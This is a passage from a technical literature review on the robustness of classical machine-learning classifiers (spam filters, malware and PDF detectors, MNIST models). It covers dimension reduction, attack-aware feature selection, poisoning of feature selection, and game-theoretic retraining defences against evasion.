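In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) reduced the input with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data vary most. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the original features. The defender keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance and trains the classifier on those alone.

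Directions with little variance are useful to an attacker because they must have large weights to affect the classifier's score much on ordinary inputs. If a linear classifier has weight $u_i$ on direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction, the typical effect on the score is $|u_i|\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. For this effect to equal 1, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 needs a weight of 0.1, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight of 10. To move the score by 1, an attacker has to shift the input by 10 in the first direction but only by 0.1 in the second.

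Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern in a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST. Apart from the direction with the most variance, which was also by far the most informative, the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. Removing the narrow directions should therefore cost the attacker more than it costs the classifier. They tested this against attackers who knew about the defence:

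| Classifier and data | Directions kept | Size of change | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST | 80 of 784 | L2, 0.5 | 99.0% | 19.8% |
| Neural network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | L2, 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Neural network, MNIST | 40 of 784 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| Linear SVM, phone motion sensors | 70 of 561 | L2, 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% |

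The defence reduced accuracy slightly, from 91.5% to 90.6% for the linear SVM on MNIST and from 96.7% to 94.4% for the one on motion-sensor data.

The benefit may come less from the number of features than from the weights. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried keeping every direction but shrinking the narrow ones, which increased the classifier's penalty for using them, much as in Kolcz and Teo's reweighting. On the neural network, a one-step attack of L2 size 1.5 succeeded 72.4% of the time without a defence, 39.2% with 40 directions kept, and 34.4% with all kept and the narrow ones shrunk. Shrinking also preserved more accuracy, at 97.3% compared with 96.7%.

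*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) repeated the test with a stronger setup, attacking 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 directions. The hardest to fool kept 25, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the network that kept all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network, a type designed for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than the 25-direction network, even without a defence. A convolutional network trained on images simplified with PCA was no more robust than one trained on the originals. Bhagoji and colleagues had also seen only a marginal gain on a convolutional network.

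*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) agrees that PCA fails for image classification when the attacker knows the model, but makes an exception for novelty detection, in which a model learns one familiar class and flags everything else. It argues that novelty detection can tolerate a much larger loss of information.

### Counting changes or dividing them by the number of features

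Bao and colleagues drew attention to the contradiction in this literature. Bhagoji and colleagues had found that reducing the dimension made evasion harder, while earlier experiments by Biggio, Fumera and Roli and by Zhang and colleagues had found that feature selection made it easier. Bao and colleagues thought those earlier comparisons unfair, because changing five features out of ten is a bigger distortion than changing five out of 500. They proposed dividing the smallest successful change by the largest possible one. For $f$ features between 0 and 1, this gives

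$$\frac{\Gamma_{\min}}{f^{1/p}}$$

where $\Gamma_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest change under the $L_p$ norm. The divisor is $f$ for L1, $\sqrt{f}$ for L2 and 1 for L-infinity.

They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on three tasks: telling handwritten 7s from 9s, detecting ransomware from 232 features, and detecting malicious PDF files from 114 features. A stronger penalty left fewer features. The table shows the digit results as the number of features fell from 784 to 10.

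| Norm | Smallest successful change | Same, divided by the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Fell to about a third | Rose 4-fold |
| L2 | Fell somewhat | Rose 7-fold |
| L-infinity | Rose 10-fold | Rose 10-fold |

The divided figures also rose on the other two tasks. Bao and colleagues averaged them over the three norms and report that using ten features made the digit classifier five times as secure, with a 4.5% loss of accuracy, and the ransomware detector 3.5 times as secure, with a 6% loss.

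Much of this improvement comes from the division. If evading the ten-feature digit classifier had taken exactly the same change as evading the full one, the L1 figure would have risen 78-fold and the L2 figure almost 9-fold. The reported rises are smaller because the attacker needed a smaller change. The L1 figures are not quite consistent, since a fall to a third in the required change should have produced a 26-fold rise, and the reported rise is 4-fold. Under L-infinity the divisor is always 1, so the tenfold increase is a real gain.

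The number of words a spammer has to change matters more to the spammer than the proportion. Suppose a filter that uses 500 words takes ten edits to evade, and one that uses 20 words takes two. By Bao and colleagues' measure, the proportion of words changed, the smaller filter is five times as secure (10% compared with 2%), even though the spammer has to change only two words instead of ten.

They defend the measure by arguing that proportionally larger changes are easier to detect. To show this, they used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that estimates how different two sets of samples are. The altered images differed from the training images 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary test images did, and the gap widened as the number of features fell. However, the statistic grew at about the same rate for altered and ordinary images, so their ratio stayed about the same. The version they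 used also tends to give larger values when there are fewer features, even if the inputs are unaltered. Carlini and Wagner found that a similar test could not distinguish 100 altered digits from natural ones when the attack was stronger, although their networks used all the pixels.

### Which features go, and how the attacker moves

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from which norm is used and which features are removed. For example, a linear classifier might have one informative feature with a weight of 4 and 100 irrelevant ones, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 picked up by chance from a small training set. A malicious input scores 2, and the irrelevant features' contributions to that score cancel out. The table shows the smallest change that reaches the boundary before and after removing the irrelevant features, and compares this with the effect of cutting filter B from five words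 to one. Fractional changes are allowed, as before.

| Norm | Irrelevant features: before → after removal | Filter B's redundant words: before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 3.13 → 0.63 |
| L2 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 1.40 → 0.63 |
| L-infinity | 0.14 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.63 |

Removing irrelevant features makes evasion harder for an attacker who changes every feature slightly, because many tiny weights add up, but makes no difference to one who changes only the strongest feature. Removing redundant features makes evasion easier for a sparse attacker and makes no difference under L-infinity. This fits Bao and colleagues' undivided results, in which fewer features made sparse attacks easier and dense ones harder. It also fits the PCA experiments, which measured changes in L2 and L-infinity and removed directions that tended to get large weights.

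The two sides still disagree about what an attacker can do with a feature after the designer has removed it. Bao and colleagues treat irrelevant and redundant features alike, and expect neither kind to be of much value to the attacker once removed. That is plausible for the background pixels of a digit but wrong for synonyms. "Money" is redundant when it serves the same purpose as "cash", so a spammer can use it in place of "cash" once the classifier ignores it. Their attacks changed only the inputs to the reduced classifier, so they could not reveal this problem. Bao and colleagues regard it as a matter of choosing good features at the outset, but the spammer benefits whether the designer never included "money" or removed it later.

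Meymani and Razavi-Far studied ordinary feature reduction again in 2026, but only their tests of changes made after training are relevant to evasion. A single result from those tests could not answer the question for both spam filters and image classifiers. A decisive experiment would have to remove redundant and irrelevant features separately, attack each version under several norms, and let the attacker substitute features that the classifier no longer uses.

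## Can features be selected with the attacker in mind?

Ordinary feature selection drops "money" once it has selected "cash", because "money" then adds almost nothing to accuracy on unaltered email. Zhang and colleagues changed the objective that feature selection maximises, so that it can keep a word because the word makes the filter harder to evade.

### Adding hardness to accuracy

Let $\theta_k$ be 1 if the defender selects feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. To choose $m$ features, Zhang and colleagues look for

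$$\max_\theta \; G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \theta_k = m$$

Here $G$ is the attack-free accuracy of a classifier that uses only the selected features, and $S$ measures how hard that classifier is to evade. The designer picks $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy a gain in $S$ is worth.

Filter B's five words show why the second term matters. Suppose they always occur together in spam, and the classifier spreads a total weight of 8 equally over however many of them it uses, with the usual bias of −3. It is equally accurate with one word or with five, but the spammer needs one deletion to evade it if it uses one word, two if it uses two or three, three if it uses four, and four if it uses all five. Only hardness, therefore, gives the designer a reason to keep all five words.

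Hardness alone would be a poor criterion, because it would favour a filter that flags every message. The accuracy term guards against this during selection, and Zhang and colleagues also compare the finished filters at the same 1% false-positive rate.

### One step of the search

There are more than $10^{107}$ ways to pick 100 words out of 500, so the designer can't try them all. Zhang and colleagues use a wrapper method, which changes the set one feature at a time and trains the actual classifier on every candidate set. In forward selection, the set starts empty and each step adds one feature:

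1. For each feature not yet in the set, train a classifier on the current set plus that feature.
2. Estimate $G$ and $S$ for each of these classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, measuring on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth has had its turn.
3. Divide $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ among the candidates.
4. Add the feature with the highest total, and go back to step 1 until the set has $m$ features.

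Backward elimination starts with every feature instead, and each step removes the one whose absence leaves the highest total.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the choice is between two words, A and B. The largest $S$ is 8, so step 3 reduces $\lambda$ to 0.0625.

| Word added | $G$ | $S$ | Rescaled hardness term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.97 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

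B wins, whereas A would have won on accuracy alone. The rescaling gives the candidate that is hardest to evade a bonus of $\lambda$, however many features the set contains. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a candidate that is 10% easier to evade than the hardest one has to be 5 percentage points more accurate to win. One extra word rarely changes a good filter's accuracy that much, so hardness probably determines the winner in many steps. All the candidates in a step have the same number of features, so dividing hardness by that number, as Bao and colleagues proposed for an L1 cost, would not change the winner.

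The search evaluates only one added word at a time, so it can miss words that help only in combination. In the filter B example, the spammer needs two deletions whether the filter uses two of the words or three. A third word therefore looks no better than a useless one, even though adding it is a step towards a filter that takes four deletions to evade. Backward elimination would detect the words' value here, because removing any one of the five immediately lowers the hardness. Such exact ties should be less common when the hardness is averaged over thousands of different emails.

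Step 2 requires a simulated attack on every malicious example. For a linear classifier with binary features, sorting the gains gives the exact answer. For a nonlinear classifier, Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent until the input evades the classifier, then move it back towards the original malicious input. They run the descent twice, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest legitimate one, and keep whichever successful result is closer to the original.

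Neither run is certain to find the smallest change, so the search can overestimate how hard a nonlinear classifier is to evade. The selection may then favour features that hinder the search rather than features that make evasion hard. Flat scores had made neural networks look robust in the same way.

### Spam filters

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary wrapper method, which maximises accuracy alone. They tested both methods with a linear classifier and a nonlinear one, an SVM with an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its distances from the training examples and can learn curved boundaries.

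| | Spam | Malicious PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | TREC 2007: 25,220 legitimate emails, 50,199 spam | 5,591 legitimate files, 5,993 malicious |
| Candidate features | 500 words, present or absent | 114 keywords, counted up to 100 |
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
| Search | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
| $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Training and test inputs in each run | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
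| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Changes allowed to the attacker | Adding or removing up to 20 words | Adding up to 50 keywords |

They chose $\lambda$ for the spam filter by trying 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the training data and taking the highest value that reduced the true-positive rate on unaltered spam by no more than 1%.

With 100, 200, 300 or 400 selected words, the two methods caught about the same amount of unaltered spam, with no statistically significant differences. When the spammer could change words, the attack-aware filter always caught significantly more, whether the spammer had perfect or limited knowledge. Perfect knowledge is the harder test because the spammer can then target the filter that the defence produced.

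With up to 20 changed words per email, even the attacker with limited knowledge could still evade the filter almost every time, provided that this attacker knew which words the filter used. Twenty words is not many for a spammer. Lowd and Meek's nine best good words were enough to get half the blocked spam past their maximum entropy filter. Attack-aware selection therefore means each message takes more work to disguise, but a spammer willing to paste in a short paragraph can still get through.

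The experiment also made two assumptions that favour the defender. The initial cut from more than 20,000 words to 500 used information gain and ignored attackers, so the attack-aware search could not recover any protective word that the cut had removed. The hardness measure counted every change by the spammer as one unit, even a swap between synonyms. A designer could put Li and Vorobeychik's cost function into $S$ instead, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

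### Malicious PDF files

A PDF file consists of objects, each labelled with a keyword that gives its type. Zhang and colleagues allowed the simulated attacker only to add keywords, as in the earlier attacks on PDF detectors, and applied this restriction both when selecting features and in the final test.

Attack-aware selection again did better on average, at 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords, without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered files. But results varied much more from run to run than for spam, perhaps because the training sets were smaller and the boundary was curved. When the attacker had perfect knowledge, only a few differences were statistically significant. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the improvement was significant for 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker could add no more than about three keywords.

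The PDF experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the spam experiment, and it is weakest when the attacker has perfect knowledge, which is the case that matters most. When the attacker has limited knowledge, the attack may sometimes fail because the substitute differs from the real detector. Only the tests with perfect knowledge rule out that cause, and in those tests the method's advantage was hard to distinguish from chance.

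In the experiment, the method mainly kept keywords that were more frequent in malicious files than in legitimate ones. Suppose one keyword appears five times in every malicious file and never in a legitimate one, and another appears five times in every legitimate file and never in a malicious one. Both separate the classes perfectly. An attacker who can only add keywords can make a malicious file match legitimate ones on the second keyword by adding it five times, but cannot remove the first.

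### The price of simulating attacks

A full forward search through the 500 words, up to a set of 499, evaluates 125,249 candidate sets. Cross-validation trains five classifiers for each set, not counting the search for the SVM's settings. Half of the 2,500 training emails are spam, so measuring hardness takes about 1,250 simulated attacks per candidate set, or about 157 million in total. Starting from 20,000 words would multiply the number of candidate sets by about 1,600.

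An ordinary wrapper method trains the same number of classifiers, so the extra computation comes from running the attacks. This takes little time for a linear filter with binary features, where each attack only requires a sort. For an RBF classifier, each attack takes many steps, and every step compares the altered file with a large part of the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra computation may not matter much, because designers usually select features offline. This is reasonable for a detector that changes once a year, but a spam filter that has to keep up with new lists of good words needs new features far more often.

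A score that is quick to compute and tracks hardness would remove the need for simulated attacks. Weight evenness, one candidate, showed almost no correlation with hardness in the test of 200 classifiers. The PDF results suggest that if attackers can only raise feature values, a designer could favour features with low values in legitimate files, which takes no training and no simulated attacks. Zhang and colleagues left this for later work.

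### Ranking features without training a classifier

A filter method, in the terminology of feature selection, scores features from the data alone and never trains the classifier. One popular filter method is mRMR, short for minimum redundancy and maximum relevance. It adds features one at a time, and a common version gives feature $j$ the score

$$I(x_j; y) - \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{k \in T} I(x_j; x_k)$$

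where $T$ is the set of features already selected and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that reveal the label, and the second penalises features that repeat what the selected ones already reveal.

The penalty on redundancy is a problem for a defender. Suppose half the emails are spam, and filter B's five words occur in all of the spam and none of the legitimate email. The first word provides one bit of information about the label. Each of the others also provides one bit about the label, but mRMR subtracts the one bit it provides about the first word, so its score is 0. A word unrelated to spam also scores 0, so mRMR does not distinguish it from a word that would force the spammer to make another deletion.

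Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, kept mRMR's two terms and added robustness under attack as a third consideration. They tested their method on spam and malicious PDF files against plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper method and Zhang and colleagues' wrapper. They report better performance under attack, comparable accuracy and a shorter running time. The attacker in these tests had perfect knowledge, so the results are relevant to an attacker who knows the defence.

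It would be surprising if a filter method regularly beat the wrapper under attack, since the wrapper measures how hard it is to evade the classifier that the defender will use. It could happen, though, because the wrapper's search is greedy and can overfit to a small training set. The claim that filter methods save time is more plausible. Huang, Wu and Li (2023) continued the work on filter methods in *Research on filter-based adversarial feature selection against evasion attacks*.

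### Weighing importance against cost

Some software features are much easier to alter than others, which a count of changes ignores. In *SecureDroid*, Chen, Hou and Ye (2017) designed a selection method for Android malware detectors that considers both how much a feature contributes to the classification and how hard it is for an attacker to manipulate.

An invented example shows why a feature's weight and the effort needed to change it both matter. Suppose a permission to send text messages has a weight of 3 in a linear detector, and removing it would take the malware author 6 units of effort because the malware makes its money from those messages. Suppose a harmless-looking screen layout has a weight of −1 and takes 0.5 units to add. Removing the permission lowers the score by half a point per unit of effort, while adding the layout lowers it by two points. The layout is therefore the better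 target for an attacker and the better candidate for removal from the model, though a designer who looked only at the weights would worry more about the permission.

Discarding features that attackers can easily change may discard useful evidence. Chen and colleagues try to avoid losing accuracy by training several classifiers with their selection method and combining them into an ensemble. They tested the system on apps from the security company Comodo and compared it with other defences against adversarial Android malware.

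The estimates of how much effort it takes to change each feature are a weak point of any method of this kind, because that effort depends on the attacker's tools. A change that takes a day of programming becomes almost effortless once someone automates it. An attacker who knows how the defender made the estimates also knows which changes to try to make easier, since the detector will rely on the features that the defender thought were hard to change. A test that keeps the effort for each change fixed can't show how well the detector would work against such an attacker, even if the simulated attacker knows every weight.

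### Learning from recorded attacks

A defender who can run real attacks and observe which features they change does not need to estimate how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, did this for Windows programs. They collected 1,033 examples of altered malware and subtracted the original feature values from the altered ones. Their selection method keeps a feature only if none of these attacks lowered its value.

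The idea relies on the same asymmetry as the PDF experiment. If an attacker can only raise the remaining features, and the classifier's score never falls when a feature rises, then no combination of these changes can turn a malicious verdict into a legitimate one. This guarantee holds for any number of changes, whereas hardness of evasion assumes that enough changes will succeed.

Gimenez and colleagues applied the method to EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs. They also built a neural network, ERDALT, whose first layer can combine features as well as drop them. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to its equivalent CreateFileEx. This lowers the count of CreateFile calls, so simple selection would drop that feature. ERDALT can instead learn to use the sum of the two counts, which doesn't change. Li and Vorobeychik's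 merged features protect a spam filter from synonyms in the same way, but ERDALT learns what to merge from the recorded attacks.

They tested each detector on 200 malicious programs that it had correctly identified, giving each of eight attacks one minute per program. In the table, AUC is the probability that a malicious program gets a higher score than a legitimate one.

| Detector | AUC | Programs that no attack got past the detector |
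|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, selected features | 95.2% | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, all features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, selected features | 93.8% | 100% |
| Neural network, all features | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The random forest's AUC fell by one percentage point, and no attack on it succeeded. In a separate test, adding only ERDALT's first layer to the ordinary neural network raised its robustness from 82% to 91% and its AUC from 91.6% to 94.3%. Without that layer, forbidding the score to fall when a feature rises reduced robustness to 71.5%. The restriction does not help as long as the attacker can lower the features that the network relies on.

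The random forest and gradient-boosted trees in the table had perfect scores against eight attacks, but other attacks might succeed. Neither model met the condition of the guarantee, because its output can fall when a feature rises. Even for the eight attacks tested, zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%.

The attacks could use the detector's output, but not its internal workings or the list of selected features. The study evaluated every defence with attacks from the same software package, so the defender had a good idea of what to expect. An attacker who knew the selection rule would look for a new transformation that lowers one of the selected features. Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge that ERDALT can learn only from the attacks in its training data, and they report no test against an attacker who adapts to it.

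Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, complain that the field lacks comprehensive ways to evaluate such defences. They consider systems in which a second model checks for signs of tampering. They call an attack oblivious if it is designed to fool only the malware detector, and adaptive if it is designed to fool both models. Attack-aware feature selection needs a similar comparison between attacks that ignore the selection and attacks designed around it.

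Feature selection also needs to be compared with adversarial training, in which the defender adds altered malware to the training data. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of methods for evading and hardening malware detectors, calls adversarial training one of the few defences that has consistently proved robust in experiments. In Gimenez and colleagues' tests, a random forest with adversarial training reached an AUC of 97.6%, higher than with selected features, but roughly one attack in twenty still succeeded. The better choice depends on whether the defender would rather tolerate those attacks or the additional errors that feature selection causes on unaltered programs.

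### Poisoned training data

All these methods learn from data which features to trust, and an attacker may be able to tamper with that data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, examined three embedded methods, which select features as part of training. Each fits a linear function $g$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \gamma\,\Omega(w)$$

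where $\Omega$ is a penalty on the weights and $\gamma$ sets its strength. LASSO uses the L1 norm, ridge regression uses half the squared L2 norm, and the elastic net mixes the two.

The attacker adds a few samples to the training set and chooses their feature values to do as much damage as possible. The attack improves them gradually:

1. Train the model on the clean data and the current poison samples.
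2. Pick one poison sample and calculate how small changes to its feature values would alter the trained weights, and so the model's objective on clean data.
3. Move the sample in the direction that makes the objective worse.
4. Go on to the next poison sample, and repeat until further changes make little difference.

Step 2 is the difficult one because the weights are the result of an optimisation. Xiao and colleagues assume that the conditions for the best weights still hold as the poison sample moves slightly. Differentiating those conditions gives a system of linear equations for the change in the weights.

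They tested the attack on the detection of malicious PDF files, using 114 keyword counts as features, 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and averaged the results over five runs. Adding 75 poison samples, which made up 20% of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's error rate from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did far less harm, so most of the damage came from choosing the feature values carefully.

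The choice of features broke down much sooner. Xiao and colleagues took the $k$ keywords with the largest absolute weights before and after poisoning, and counted the number $r$ that appeared in both sets. With $d$ keywords in total, their stability index is

$$\frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The similarity score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they overlap only as much as two random sets would. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, 0 corresponds to an overlap of about eight keywords. LASSO's choices became almost random when less than 5% of the training samples were poison (at most 15 files added to the original 300). The attacker didn't need the defender's training data, since poison samples prepared on similar data worked about as well.

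Ridge regression was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it keeps more features and spreads its weights more evenly, so each training sample has less influence. LASSO is designed to cope with random variation in the data, but a poisoning attack pushes consistently in one direction.

Their experiment supports the claim that an attacker can disrupt feature selection, but not their conclusion that an attacker can control it almost at will. A stability index of 0 shows that the original features have gone, but not that the attacker chose the replacements. They also describe an attack that would steer the selection towards features that are easy to change later to evade the classifier, but they did not test it. That attack would be more useful to a spammer than a general rise in errors, which the defender would probably notice.

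Filter methods are also vulnerable to poisoning. Liu and Ditzler (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR*, designed an attack specifically for mRMR, the method Wu and Li built on. Adding a robustness term to mRMR doesn't protect its relevance and redundancy terms from false data.

Xiao and colleagues did not test wrapper methods, but Zhang and colleagues' method estimates both accuracy and hardness from the training data. Because hardness is an average, a few extreme examples can distort it. If disguising a typical spam message takes eight changes, and 5% of the spam in the training set is poison that takes 60, the average rises to 10.6. If an attacker could raise the average only for feature sets that contain a particular word, that word would look protective when it isn't. The attacker would not need false labels, because the poison could be real spam that the defender collects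 and labels correctly. Using the median number of changes would prevent a few extreme messages from inflating the estimate, but the classifier would still learn its weights from the poisoned emails.

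## Can the learner choose features and weights together against a strategic attacker?

Zhang and colleagues account for the attacker when they select features, but then train the classifier on those features as if nobody would attack it. Li and Vorobeychik described the problem of cross-substitution in a 2014 paper and also proposed two defences against it. One merges interchangeable features before training. The other trains a linear classifier against each attacker's best reply, and drops features in the same calculation by setting their weights to zero.

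### Merging interchangeable words

In equivalence-based classification, the designer divides the features into groups of substitutes and replaces each group with a single feature. If the original features record whether a word is present, the new one is 1 when an email contains any word in the group. If the original features are word counts, the new one is their sum.

The table gives invented figures for a group of two words, assuming that no email contains both. The weights are naive Bayes log ratios.

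| Feature | Spam containing it | Legitimate email containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 40% | 2% | +3.0 |
| money | 30% | 20% | +0.4 |
| cash or money | 70% | 22% | +1.2 |

With separate features, a spammer who replaces "cash" with "money" lowers the score by 2.6 points. Merging the features stops the swap from changing the score, but it also gives a strong sign of spam the same weight as a weak one. Spam that mentions "cash" now gets 1.2 points instead of 3.0, and a legitimate email that mentions "money" gets 1.2 instead of 0.4.

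Merging misspellings with the correct word loses information too. Hardly anyone writes "claerance" in legitimate email, so a filter trained on emails containing it could treat the misspelling itself as evidence of spam.

The groups are also hard to choose. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker could swap words that differ by up to two letters. "Cash" is two letters away from "wish", and "wish" is one letter away from "with", but "cash" and "with" differ by three. The designer must either separate two words that the attacker can swap or put all three in one group, whose feature would then be nearly useless because it is 1 whenever an email contains "with". Even well-chosen groups don't stop a spammer from deleting every word in a group or finding a substitute that the designer didn't list.

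### A filter that moves first

The second defence is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the followers respond to it. The learner commits to weights $w$. Each malicious training email $x_i$ represents a separate attacker who would ideally send exactly that email. Let $F(x_i; w)$ be what this attacker sends instead: the cheapest version that the filter accepts, or the original if even the cheapest one costs more than the attacker will tolerate. The learner solves

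$$\min_w \; \alpha \sum_{y_i=-1} \max(0,\, 1 + w \cdot x_i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{y_i=+1} \max(0,\, 1 - w \cdot F(x_i; w)) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first sum is the hinge loss on legitimate email, and the second is the loss on spam after the attackers respond. The designer uses $\alpha$ to set the balance between false alarms and misses. The L1 penalty pushes weights to zero, so it would normally drop "money" once the filter has "cash". But if dropping "money" makes evasion feasible, the second sum rises, and the learner keeps the word if that rise is larger than the reduction in the penalty.

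Here the learner accounts for how the spammer will respond to a filter before deploying it, whereas Dalvi and colleagues adjusted their filter for the spammer's response to the previous one.

FDROP also trains against a reply to the current weights, but its adversary tries to maximise the learner's loss. A spammer may only want to get past the filter with as few deletions as possible. Filter B, for example, has five equally weighted words and a bias of −3. If each weight is 1.5, a spammer who will delete at most three words can only lower the score to 0, which the filter still flags, so the spammer sends the original and the loss is 0. If the weights are very slightly lower, three deletions succeed and the loss jumps to just over 1. FDROP's loss for $K = 3$ instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the weights rise from 1.5 to 2, so FDROP keeps raising the weights beyond the point where the spammer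 gives up.

The Stackelberg model avoids this excess caution, but the jumps make its objective non-convex, so ordinary descent methods may not find the best weights.

### Turning the attackers' choices into constraints

Li and Vorobeychik write the game as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Number the altered emails that attackers could send, and let $c_{ai}$ be the cost of email $a$ to attacker $i$. Set $r_a$ to 1 if the filter accepts email $a$, and $z_{ai}$ to 1 if attacker $i$ chooses it. Each attacker chooses exactly one email, and for every possible email $a'$,

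$$\sum_a z_{ai}\, c_{ai} \le c_{a'i} + M(1 - r_{a'})$$

where $M$ is a very large number. If the filter accepts $a'$, the attacker's choice can't cost more than $a'$ does. If the filter blocks $a'$, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect.

The score of the chosen email multiplies the unknown $z_{ai}$ by the unknown weights, which a linear program doesn't allow. The remedy is to replace each product $z\,w_j$ with a new variable $m$ that satisfies

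$$-Mz \le m \le Mz, \qquad w_j - M(1-z) \le m \le w_j + M(1-z)$$

When $z$ is 0, these inequalities force $m$ to be 0, and when $z$ is 1 they force it to equal $w_j$.

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) lists all the constraints, but they don't seem to require that the filter accept the chosen email. The solver optimises the learner's objective, so without that requirement it could assign an attacker an easy disguise that the filter still blocks.

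Li and Vorobeychik told a NeurIPS reviewer that the number of constraints is on the order of $m \cdot 2^n$ for $m$ malicious emails and $n$ features. For the 1,586 spam emails in their Enron training set and only 30 words as features, that is about 1.7 trillion constraints. They used two shortcuts to reduce this number.

The first is to sort the malicious emails into 100 clusters and treat the average of each cluster as one attacker's ideal email. In the tests, 80 to 100 clusters were enough for nearly the best error rate. The averages usually contain fractions of words, so they don't correspond to real emails. The clustering also used straight-line distance, which separates two emails that differ only by a synonym, even if the attacker regards them as equivalent.

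The second shortcut, constraint generation, avoids listing every altered email in advance:

1. Start with a few random altered emails.
2. Solve the program as if attackers could send only the emails on the list.
3. Attack the resulting filter with an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, once for each representative attacker, and add the results to the list.
4. Go back to step 2 until the list stops changing.

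The 2014 paper describes this procedure's solution as locally optimal, while the 2018 paper calls it optimal. Local optimality is the safer claim, because the clusters only approximate the attackers and Lowd and Meek's algorithm can miss an attacker's best evasion.

### Small filters and attackers with few tests

Li and Vorobeychik compared both defences with an ordinary support vector machine and with two versions of a Stackelberg method by Brückner and Scheffer (2011). They used the Enron, Ling-spam and web-advertisement data from their feature-reduction experiment. In one setting the attacker had a cost limit of 5 and could make up to 5 queries, and in the other the cost limit was 20 and the query limit was 10.

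On Enron, merging features often did significantly better than both versions of the earlier game. Merging did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even the ordinary support vector machine made few errors. The new Stackelberg model did best in every comparison. Li and Vorobeychik call the margin dramatic, but they plot the error rates without giving the numbers.

These attackers were weak, making only five or ten queries, while Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer made thousands. The filters were also small. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) report in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that the Stackelberg method can handle only 10 to 30 features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a filter with thousands of words.

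The Stackelberg model gave more words a nonzero weight as the number of permitted queries rose, which supports the claim that stronger attackers call for more features. Unlike the earlier evidence for this claim, this result doesn't depend on finding the lowest point of nearly flat error curves.

In 2018 Li and Vorobeychik also compared the Stackelberg model with a support vector machine that uses an L-infinity penalty, which matches an attack of limited L1 size. The Stackelberg model again did significantly better. This is plausible, because the penalty fits binary features poorly and doesn't account for an attacker who may give up.

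Their 2015 paper, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, separates the two problems again. It uses learning only to infer what attackers prefer. A separate optimisation then determines how to act on each input, and can randomise these decisions and respect practical limits.

### Retraining until no evasion is new

The 2016 framework, RAD, replaces the integer program with a loop that works with any learning method:

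1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. For each original malicious example, work out the attacker's best reply to this classifier.
3. Add each reply to the training set, labelled malicious, unless it is already there.
4. Retrain and repeat until step 2 produces nothing new.

RAD selects features only if its underlying learning method does, for example through an L1 penalty. If the features are binary, the attacker has finitely many possible replies, so the loop must end. In the experiments where it ended, it usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

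The attacker in most of these experiments minimises

$$g(x') + c(x', x_i)$$

and sends the original if the result would still be blocked. This attacker doesn't stop at the boundary, but continues as long as further changes lower the score by more than they cost. Li and colleagues approximate the best reply by picking features at random and changing each one in whatever way helps most. They repeat the search from several starting points because a single run can get stuck.

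On Enron email with 30 binary features, RAD did nearly as well as the Stackelberg program and ran much faster. It also scaled to 2,000 words on Enron and 784 pixels on MNIST. Li and colleagues tested it there with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. The ordinary versions of all three did badly when the attacker faced little penalty for changing inputs. With RAD, their accuracy hardly depended on the size of that penalty. RAD never significantly reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs and sometimes improved it.

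### What the guarantee covers

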